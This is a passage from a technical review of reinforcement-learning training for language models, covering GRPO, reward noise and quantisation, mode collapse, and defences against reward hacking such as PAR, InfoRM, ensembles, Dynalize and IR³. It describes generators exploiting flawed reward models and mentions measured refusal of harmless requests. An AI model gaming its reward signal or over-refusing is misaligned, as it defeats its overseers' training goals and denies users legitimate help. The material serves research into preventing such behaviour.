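Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on probability changes reinforces habits the model already has, such as solving problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards under this limit mainly change the model's entropy and carry little information about which answers are good.

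Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

The outcome also depends on the individual checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one of which had seen 5 billion more tokens, on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed.

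Wei and colleagues knew of this problem, so they tested other model families. ReDit's final gains on GSM8K were between 2 and 4 points for the Llama and Mistral models, slightly more than for Qwen. The special response of Qwen models therefore can't explain all of ReDit's benefit. It could explain part of the 4.5-point gain on MATH, the largest they report, which they measured only on a Qwen model. Training the same model with noise as the only reward would show how much.

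### Handling ties without noise

Without division by the standard deviation, small noise and small gaps between the classifier's scores stay small. In the table of four correct answers, A's advantage would be +0.011 instead of +1.50. ReDit improved Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, about as much as it improved GRPO, so the full-sized random advantages are unlikely to be the source of the gain.

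Omitting the division by the standard deviation also changes which prompts matter most. Bay and Yearick show that the multiplier on each update becomes the standard deviation squared, which gives less weight to prompts that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. In Wang and colleagues' test on a real model with half a billion parameters, the two variants averaged 34.24% and 34.23% over eight maths benchmarks.

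A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that is 0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produces random advantages of about 0.13 in a tied group, rather than the 1 that group-level division would produce. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that in a run with fractional rewards and the usual group-level division, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With batch-level division, training on the same kind of reward kept improving. Once the researchers controlled output length, however, group-level division was stable and worked better on a 2-billion-parameter model.

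*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) weights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by a fixed temperature τ. If noise shifts each reward by at most δ, each weight changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/τ). With δ at 0.01 and τ at 0.5, the weight changes by at most about 4%.

Other methods avoid tied groups or find a different signal in them. DAPO, a version of GRPO, discards tied groups and samples more answers until enough groups contain both passes and failures. It learned fastest in Bay and Yearick's simulation but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some methods that skip prompts they predict will produce ties, and others that calculate advantages from the generator's uncertainty about each token. *BV-Blend* uses a baseline that includes results from earlier in training.

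In Wei and colleagues' comparison, discarding tied groups gave 88.0% on GSM8K, below ReDit's 90.8%. The comparison is flawed because its row for plain GRPO exactly repeats the figures from the reward-model experiment. The main GRPO run reached 89.1%, so discarding ties apparently made the result worse.

Discarding ties can leave a learned classifier's errors as the only training signal. Suppose the generator writes only good texts, and the classifier wrongly fails 2% of them. About 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one such mistake, and the rest will tie. If the trainer keeps only the untied groups, every update comes from a classifier error, and a good text that is the only one in its group to fail gets an advantage of −2.65. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that discarding ties did no better than plain GRPO when the training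 data contained genuine labelling errors.

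## How do coarse and noisy scores affect output diversity?

Quantising scores can preserve variety, because good texts in the same level earn the same reward, which removes the incentive to favour one of them. If the objective includes a KL penalty, tied texts should keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model, but without the penalty, training tends to concentrate on a few of them even though their rewards are equal.

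### From score gaps to probability ratios

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where π is the generator and ρ the reference model. The optimum given earlier can be written with a constant, *Z*, that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

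To prove that this is the optimum, we take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/ρ(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we put this into the first formula, ρ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof.

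*Z* cancels when we compare two texts, so a score gap of Δ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δ/β). This is the rule we used earlier, and *GARDO* (2025) derives it for image generation.

If two good texts score 0.97 and 0.90 and β is 0.02, the first text's probability relative to the second's grows by a factor of exp(0.07/0.02), or about 33. If a threshold at 0.5 instead gives both texts a reward of 1, the factor is exp(0), or 1.

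The table applies this to the three good hotel continuations from earlier, assuming that the reference model wrote them equally often.

| Raw score | Share after training on raw scores | Share after training on one shared level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.94 | 18% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 33% |

Two samples from the generator trained on raw scores would differ 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the generator trained on one level.

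The result depends heavily on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a very weak penalty, such as β = 0.001, effectively leaves a single answer. At that setting, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the relative probability of the higher-scoring text by about 22,000. Every text that the reference model can write keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, but one that appears once in 22,000 samples is practically absent from the output.

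A trainer may not need such a weak penalty. Suppose 10% of the reference model's texts are good. With rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman's formulas show that a β of about 0.23 makes 90% of the trained generator's texts good. If good texts score around 0.94 and bad ones 0.40, training on raw scores needs a β of about 0.12 for the same result. Training then raises the probability of the text at 0.97, relative to the one at 0.90, by a factor of only 1.8. Small gaps between good texts therefore sharply reduce variety mainly when β is set much lower than necessary.

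Equal rewards also preserve any imbalance in the reference model. If the reference model writes one good text 99 times as often as another, equal rewards keep the ratio at 99 to 1, whatever the value of β. For this reason, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that equal rewards often define a target distribution with one dominant answer. Their method, MARA, gives rare good texts extra reward. In this example, the rarer text would need an extra reward of β log 99, or about 0.09 when β is 0.02, to become as common as the other.

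### When a boundary separates similar texts

In this example, the score levels are 0.1 wide, with a boundary at 0.90, and each text receives the midpoint of its level. β is again 0.02, and the factor shows how much the higher-scoring text gains relative to the other.

| Raw scores | Factor with raw scores | Rewards after quantising | Factor after quantising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 and 0.91 | 20 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1 |
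| 0.901 and 0.899 | 1.1 | 0.95 and 0.85 | 148 |

Quantising the scores removes a large difference between texts within a level and creates a much larger one between texts on either side of a boundary. If the reference model wrote two texts scoring 0.901 and 0.899 equally often, the trained generator would write the first 99% of the time.

Quantiles make this hard to avoid, because they split the texts into groups of equal size whether or not the groups differ in quality. Suppose a trainer sorts the reference model's texts into five quantiles and raises the reward by 0.1 from each quantile to the next. At the optimum, the top fifth of the texts receives 99% of the probability, even if the other four fifths are just as good.

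The trainer can reduce the damage by spacing rewards closer together. Halving the step from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the factor from 148 to 12, but also weakens the preference for texts that really are better.

Noise added after quantising leaves these factors unchanged because it doesn't change any text's average reward. A little noise added before quantising would reduce the reward gap between texts just either side of a boundary. With noise of width 0.02, the texts at 0.901 and 0.899 would receive 0.905 and 0.895 on average, and the factor would fall from 148 to 1.6. But texts slightly further apart, at 0.91 and 0.89, would still differ by a factor of 148, and the texts at 0.97 and 0.91 would still tie.

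### Why ties alone don't preserve variety

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the objective does not distinguish among good texts. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a generator that always gives the same correct answer receives as much reward as one that gives every correct answer equally often. The outcome then depends on how training proceeds, and common answers have an advantage because the generator samples them more often.

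Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this process for a simple generator with one logit for each answer:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here *p* is an answer's probability and *a* is its advantage. If two answers are equally good, they have the same advantage, and the right side becomes *a*(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>j</sub>). While that advantage is positive, the more common answer keeps gaining probability relative to the other.

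Suppose a generator initially writes one good text 30% of the time, another equally good text 20% and a bad text 50%. Solving the equation gives the following shares.

| Good texts as a share of all output | First text's share of good output | Second text's share of good output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The drift comes from the difference in reward between the bad text and the others. If every text had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change. Random sampling does not contribute to the drift, because this calculation uses exact average updates.

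Adding a KL penalty changes the optimum to one that keeps the reference model's ratios. Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable regardless of regularisation, because their equation describes training on expected reward alone.

Sampling can also reduce diversity even when all correct answers start out equally likely. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary correct answer from this starting point. Recovery is difficult because an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples. The generator rarely learns from it, and reinforcing the other answers makes it rarer still.

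Without a baseline, a model's outputs can keep drifting toward less variety after every bad answer has disappeared. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find paths through a network of 100 points. A valid path earned 1 and an invalid one 0, with no baseline and no KL penalty. The model reached 100% training accuracy but kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each pair of endpoints.

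The reason is that random steps tend to unbalance a distribution even when they average zero. For *n* equally good answers with logits *z*, the distance from an even spread is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k z_k - \log n$$

This function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so random changes to the logits that average zero increase it on average.

Reward noise can cause the same drift. GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group tie, but noise breaks the tie and produces full-sized random advantages. Averaged over many runs, these would reduce variety unless the KL penalty or entropy bonus counteracted them. TOLE's published update has no baseline, so tokens with tied rewards would drift even without noise, although TOLE includes both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

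### Experiments on collapse

Sinha and colleagues used a grid with two destinations of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a continuous space with four equally high peaks of reward. GRPO put all its probability on one peak. When they reduced the reward for crowded regions, each peak received between 24% and 26% of the probability.

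Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured the share of those answers that the model found. All runs used a KL penalty. Their alternative to plain GRPO divides each answer's reward by the number of times the answer appears in its group.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
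| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model lost variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, that number fell to as low as 22. Storing one example of each solution and regularly training equally on all of them increased both accuracy and variety.

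These experiments used rewards that a program or formula calculates exactly. Dividing rewards by frequency could be dangerous with a learned classifier, because it would also favour rare texts that the classifier scores too highly. Suppose a group contains seven copies of a good review that scores 0.94 and one "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" that scores 0.99. The good review's reward becomes 0.94 ÷ (7/8), or 1.07, while the repetitive text's becomes 0.99 ÷ (1/8), or 7.92.

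A KL penalty can also fail to preserve diversity if the generator can't represent the optimum. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and rewards those whose first and last digits match. The generator chose each digit based only on the previous one, so it had no direct access to the first digit when choosing the last. The easiest way to get the reward was to repeat a digit. With β at 0.1, the generator wrote "000" 97% of the time, although eight other sequences had the same reward. Modern language models can use all the preceding text, but Dymetman argues that they can't always represent the optimum either.

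The penalty's effect also depends on how the code calculates it. The loss in *Probe with Participation Trophies* includes β times the average of log π − log ρ over the sampled tokens. When the training code differentiates this term, ρ disappears, so the update would be the same with any reference model, and the term can't pull the generator back towards the reference model's balance. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids the problem because the ratio then affects the size of each update.

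### Training on the best level alone

In Quark, every quantile contributes to training, including the worst. Lu and colleagues tested what happened when they used only the best one.

| Measure | All five quantiles | Best quantile only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average worst-case toxicity | 0.194 | 0.115 |
| At least one toxic text in 25 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 12.7 | 21.9 |
| dist-2 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
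| dist-3 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

When the generator trained on only the top quantile, toxicity fell by 41%, but dist-2 fell by nearly half and the text became much less fluent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the generator overfitted to the texts in that quantile. Keeping the lower quantiles in training evidently matters, though this could simply be because the top quantile holds only a fifth of the pool. Training on a random fifth would help to separate the two explanations.

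Removing the KL penalty, by contrast, left dist-2 at 0.79 and dist-3 at 0.83. At least by these measures, Quark's diversity seems to come more from imitating the whole pool than from the penalty. Sampling new texts more often also increased diversity for the same number of training updates.

The result is relevant to other methods with two reward levels. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 and 0, no baseline and no KL penalty has the same loss as imitating only the successful samples. A threshold used this way amounts to training on the best level alone. Subtracting a baseline also trains the generator to avoid the failed texts, but it doesn't balance the successful ones against each other, as the worked example with two good texts showed.

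### What dist-n misses

Dist-n counts word sequences, so it can't detect the same idea in different words. "The film was delightful", "What a charming picture" and "I found this movie lovely" make the same point, but no word pair appears twice across the three reviews. TOLE's dist-3 figures therefore can't show whether its reviews kept repeating an idea.

Broken text can also score well on diversity. In Lu and colleagues' sentiment experiments, an older steering method produced text with a perplexity of 142 and a dist-2 of 0.86, slightly above plain GPT-2's 0.85.

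Newer studies often count different solutions instead of different words. Lochab and colleagues use Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* answers is correct, and also compare the equations in correct solutions. Their method, which adds a penalty for favouring some correct answers over others, raised Pass@64 on a maths competition by up to 10 percentage points. However, both Pass@K and the number of distinct correct answers in a fixed number of samples rise with accuracy as well as variety.

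To separate accuracy from variety, d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct answers differ:

$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where *q*<sub>c</sub> is solution *c*'s share of the correct answers. Suppose one generator is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions. Another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second 10% of the time.

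| Generator | Distinct correct solutions in 8 samples, on average | Chance that two correct answers differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 20% of the time, four solutions | 1.35 | 75% |
| Always right, two solutions | 1.57 | 18% |

The more accurate generator finds more distinct solutions in eight samples, even though its correct answers are much less varied. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 answers to 128 graph-colouring problems, and all were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical.

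This measure needs a program that checks whether two solutions are the same, and no such program exists for restaurant reviews or stories. One substitute is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts or images. Shekhawat and colleagues use this distance for images. Another is to ask a second language model whether two texts differ in meaning, which takes more computation and makes the result depend on that model's answers.

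## How do other defences compare?

Quantising and noise do little when the classifier scores a bad text far too highly. Other defences can limit or correct such errors by reshaping the whole score, restraining the generator, improving the classifier, or adding new feedback during training. Most can also be combined with quantised scores.

### Reshaping the score

Preference As Reward (PAR) compares each answer with the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, define the new reward as

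$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m)\big)$$

where *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>M</sub> are the reference model's answers and σ is again the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to that reference answer. The researchers normally used ten reference answers per prompt, but one worked about as well, so the extra cost can be small.

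The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens as the new answer pulls ahead.

| Lead over the reference answer | PAR reward | Gain from one more point | Reward with a threshold at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 |

PAR limits what the generator can gain from an extreme score, as a threshold does, but its reward has no sudden jump. Answers with leads of −0.01 and +0.01 get rewards of 0.4975 and 0.5025, whereas the threshold gives them 0 and 1. The drawback is that PAR never gives unequal scores the same reward, so a consistent quirk always gets slightly more reward.

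Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, using PPO. After one pass through the training prompts, they used a language model to compare the trained model's answers with the reference model's.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Answer length, relative to the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
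| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the generator's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce exploitation. During a second pass through the data, the rescaled score also began to fail, while PAR's win rate stayed high.

The result for raw scores makes PAR look more necessary than it may be. The KL penalty in these runs had a weight of only 0.005, and in a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint (a copy of the generator saved during training). Its main benefit is keeping the generator good for longer.

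PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the win rate with PAR finished near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). The researchers attribute PAR's larger benefit under PPO to PPO's second network, which learns poorly from very large rewards.

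GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute. Suppose four answers lead the reference answer by 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 points. PAR compresses their rewards to between 0.982 and 0.987, but the division spreads them out again. The advantages run from −1.38 to +1.30, almost the same as the −1.34 to +1.34 from raw scores. If a threshold gave all four answers the same reward, every advantage would be zero.

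### Restraining the generator

The KL penalty lowers the reward for text that the reference model is unlikely to produce, regardless of the classifier's score. It can therefore discourage a bad text with a high score, provided that the reference model rarely produces anything similar. The penalty also discourages good but unusual text, and it requires running the reference model on every sampled text.

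Whether the penalty prevents exploitation depends on its size relative to the reward. If a pattern appears in a fraction *p* of the reference model's texts, the cheapest way to produce it every time costs

$$\beta \log \frac{1}{p}$$

For a pattern that appears once in a million texts, this is 13.8β, or 0.14 when β is 0.01. A preference reward model's scores can differ by several points, so a pattern it badly overrates is still worth producing. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used a β of 0.01 with a small reward model and measured true quality with a larger one. Under the ordinary reward model, true quality rose early in training and then collapsed.

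A larger β strengthens the penalty but also limits real improvement. If the penalty is too small to outweigh the undeserved reward, it can delay exploitation but not prevent it, because the generator still gains by moving towards the overrated text.

Developers who use early stopping expect exploitation to occur eventually and keep a checkpoint from before it does much damage. This saves training time, but they must regularly test the generator with something other than the reward classifier. Early stopping can catch any kind of error that the test detects, including bad text that the classifier scores highly, though it can't remove habits the generator learned before the checkpoint.

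Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor. On a benchmark of simulated conversations scored from 1 to 6, its best checkpoint reached 3.69, but its average near the end of training was 3.39, so stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided a 0.30-point drop. The researchers chose that checkpoint afterwards using the same benchmark, which makes early stopping look slightly better than it would be in practice.

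With PAR, the exact time at which training stops matters less because quality stays high for longer. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so developers could use the plateau as a signal to stop.

### Using several classifiers

An ensemble scores each text with several classifiers, on the assumption that they won't all make the same mistake. Suppose four classifiers give "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, and give a good review scores between 0.90 and 0.93. Averaging gives the repetitive text a score of 0.66, and taking the lowest score gives it 0.30. A third method subtracts a penalty that grows with the classifiers' disagreement. All three methods rank the good review first, which quantising the first classifier's score could not do.

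An ensemble fails when its classifiers share a mistake. Four classifiers trained on Pang and colleagues' mislabelled Sudoku grids would probably all accept invalid grids ending in 7. Ensembles are also slow. In Fu and Xue's tests, four reward models took four times as long as one to train and to score a batch.

Merging reduces the computation needed for scoring by combining several trained models into one. WARM, an earlier method, averages the weights of separately trained reward models. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it reached a win rate of 60.7% after one pass through the data, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary reward model, but its performance declined during the second pass.

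Fu and Xue instead copy parts of one network to create eight "experts", train them together on human preferences and merge them back into a network of the original size. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring is just as fast.

A language model compared answers from a generator with 1.1 billion parameters, trained with the merged model, to those from a generator trained with the ordinary reward model. It judged the first generator's answers better in 36.4% of pairs and worse in 21.3%. Against a generator trained with an averaged ensemble, it judged them better in 22.0% of pairs and worse in 17.6%. With the merged model, true quality still fell after its peak, but much less than with the ordinary reward model.

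These reward models were weak, so the results may not carry over to better ones. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary model chose the better answer in 44.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the merged model did so in 57.6%.

### Discarding irrelevant features

An information bottleneck limits how much detail about a text can influence its score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use one in a reward model called InfoRM. The network turns each text into an internal summary, and a small second network calculates the score from that summary. Training aims to maximise

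$$I(S;Y) - \kappa\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here *X* is a pair of texts, *S* is their summary and *Y* records which text people preferred. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the preference. The second penalises any other detail the summary retains, and κ sets the size of the penalty.

InfoRM adds random noise to the summary during training and penalises features strong enough to remain readable through the noise. If a feature barely helps to predict preferences, the penalty outweighs its benefit, so the classifier learns to drop it. Reward noise, by contrast, comes after the classifier has learned which features to use, so it can't remove any of them.

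Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM without a KL penalty to a standard reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the trained generators' answers to prompts testing helpfulness and prompts testing harmlessness. Each cell gives InfoRM's wins and losses, and the remaining pairs of answers were ties.

| Generator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
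| Mistral-7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% |

InfoRM did much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness, where the penalty appears to have held back real improvement. The two did about equally well on harmlessness, because some exploitation continued under InfoRM late in training.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown most of InfoRM's advantage. For Mistral-7B, InfoRM chose the more helpful answer in 73.6% of held-out pairs, and the standard reward model did so in 73.7%. On a benchmark of less familiar texts, InfoRM scored 72.1% and the standard model 70.0%.

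Miao and colleagues also found that exploitative answers had unusual summaries, far from those of the generator's original answers. They measured this distance relative to the normal spread in each direction and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. With this addition, InfoRM beat the standard model with a KL penalty on both kinds of prompt for all four generators. The share of answers with unusual summaries rose sharply when exploitation began, so it could also be used to decide when to stop training early.

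An information bottleneck keeps any feature that predicts the labels, including a misleading one. In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment with the bottom row, InfoRM's objective would favour keeping that row and discarding the others, because checking one row takes less information than checking the whole grid.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian model treats its internal quantities as uncertain and represents them by probability distributions instead of single values. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from a list of factors, none of which can be negative:

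$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

where θ<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly factor *k* is present in a text and Φ<sub>k</sub> is the factor's weight across all texts. The model starts from the assumption that most of these numbers are close to zero, and the data must provide evidence for anything larger. The weights of unhelpful factors shrink towards zero, which removes their influence on every score. This adds little computation.

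The model relies much less on length than an ordinary reward model does. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. The model reduces the bonus for length itself, whereas quantising would hide it only between texts in the same level.

The model also tolerates errors in its training labels. Duan and colleagues trained it on 40,000 comparisons with varying shares of wrong labels. With 40% wrong, it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model trained with 10% to 20% wrong. This tolerance may not extend to errors with a consistent pattern, such as Pang and colleagues' mislabelled grids, because the pattern would look like evidence for a factor.

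The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. GPT-4.1 judged the trained generator's output better than the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's in 49.9% of pairs and worse in 22.4%. Two human experts rated 50 pairs, and their average figures were 51% and 31%. These comparisons show that training improved the generator, but an ordinary reward model might have improved it too.

### Adding penalties during training

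Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues propose, looks for exploitation while the generator is learning. It has four steps:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that the reward model favours.
2. It describes a flaw as a rule that a judge can check on a single answer, such as asking several questions at once.
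3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against all the current rules, and each broken rule lowers the reward.
4. Dynalize drops a rule once none of the sampled answers break it.

The reward at training step *t* is

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where 𝓑<sub>t</sub> is the current set of rules, *h*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer breaks rule *j* and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5.

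The method catches habits that become tiresome when repeated across thousands of answers, though each instance is harmless. With the reward model alone, the share of the counsellor's replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't measure how often a phrase recurs across answers, and quantising its scores or adding noise doesn't change that.

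Near the end of training, the counsellor trained with Dynalize averaged 3.84 on the benchmark, higher than the 3.69 that perfectly timed early stopping would have kept. In creative writing, Dynalize averaged 60.8 out of 100 near the end, compared with 58.9 for the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone.

The language model that wrote the rules also judged the results, but two other judges confirmed Dynalize's lead in counselling. Baldo and colleagues report no human ratings, and the counselling comparison uses one main run per method. Dynalize also has to run a second language model on every answer, and it can't penalise a habit until the habit appears. The generator might eventually learn to fool the judge as well.

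### Retraining the classifier

Another defence is to retrain the classifier on the generator's latest output. This has a precedent in adversarial text generation, where a classifier is trained to tell human text from generated text and the generator is rewarded when its output is classified as human. Training alternates between the two, so a trick that worked in one round may fail in the next. No one has to label the texts, because their source is already known. Repeatedly retraining a classifier that scores quality is much more expensive, because someone has to judge the new texts.

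Retraining can correct a bad text's high score, which quantising and noise can't, but the generator may find another weakness. Baldo and colleagues tested this with the flaws Dynalize had found. They added about 15,000 new comparisons, in which the worse answer broke at least one rule, to the original 30,000. The retrained model's test accuracy barely changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new generator on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the flaws Dynalize found in a run with the new reward model were different from the earlier ones.

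This was a single round of retraining, so it doesn't show what continuous retraining would achieve. The result does support Pang and colleagues' suspicion that a generator that can no longer use one favoured word would switch to another. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons, which requires no new labels but can't supply examples of flaws absent from the old data.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) repair a generator after training. They compare its answers with the original model's to reconstruct the reward that training appears to have taught it. They then split this reward into features and look for ones that are unusually strong in known examples of exploitation. Further training removes or penalises those features.

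Their tests also compare several other defences. The first two columns use a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. The last column comes from another experiment, on excessive caution.

| Defence | True score | Reward minus true score | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
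| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, penalising the features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The KL penalty partly reduced exploitation, narrowing the gap between reward and true score by about a quarter. IR³ had an advantage over the other methods because it uses labelled examples of the exploitation it is meant to remove. It needs roughly 100 to 500 of them, which developers won't have for a flaw that nobody has noticed. Beigi and colleagues did not include quantised scores in the comparison.

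### Combining them with quantised scores

The KL penalty may be the most useful defence to combine with quantising, because quantising caps the reward for a bad text. Suppose the reference model writes good texts 10% of the time and one kind of nonsense once in a million texts. The good texts score 1, the nonsense scores 4 and everything else scores 0. With β at 0.1, the optimum for raw scores is almost pure nonsense. With a threshold at 0.5, the nonsense and the good texts get the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 1 to 100,000, and good texts make up more than 99.9% of the output. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the example shows how the two defences together can control an error that neither would control alone.

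Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustered scores together with a stronger KL penalty. On competition maths, the two weaker reward models, GRM and ArmoRM, had their highest averages with this combination. Skywork V2 had its lowest, apparently because one of the three runs failed, so adding a second defence isn't always safe.

Ensembles, merged models, InfoRM and Bayesian reward models all produce ordinary scores, which a trainer can quantise. With an ensemble, the order of averaging and quantising affects how many values the reward can take. If four classifiers each pass or fail a text and the trainer averages the results, the reward has five possible values instead of two. A text near the classifiers' boundaries can then gain a quarter of a point by passing one more classifier. Averaging the raw scores first and then applying one threshold keeps the reward at two values.

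PAR and quantising also complement each other. If a trainer rounds the PAR reward to the nearest tenth, the level around 0.5 covers leads from −0.2 to +0.2 points, while the top level covers every lead above 2.9. The levels are narrow when the new answer and the reference answer score alike, and they widen as the gap between their scores grows. This suits Fu and colleagues' finding that the reward model's estimates tracked the judge's verdicts only up to a preference probability of about 0.8.

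Zhang and colleagues' experiment with an empathetic chatbot comes closest to comparing PAR with a hard threshold, because one of their rewards was essentially PAR with one reference answer. Their binary reward delayed exploitation longer than a continuous one. Viswanathan and colleagues made the other direct comparison, a benchmark test in which clustering beat clipping and ensembling.

Dynalize's penalties should come after quantising. Suppose a trainer rounds scores to whole numbers and an answer scores 3.4. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 first gives 2.9, which rounds to 3, the same reward as without the penalty. Rounding first and then subtracting gives 2.5, so the penalty keeps its full effect.

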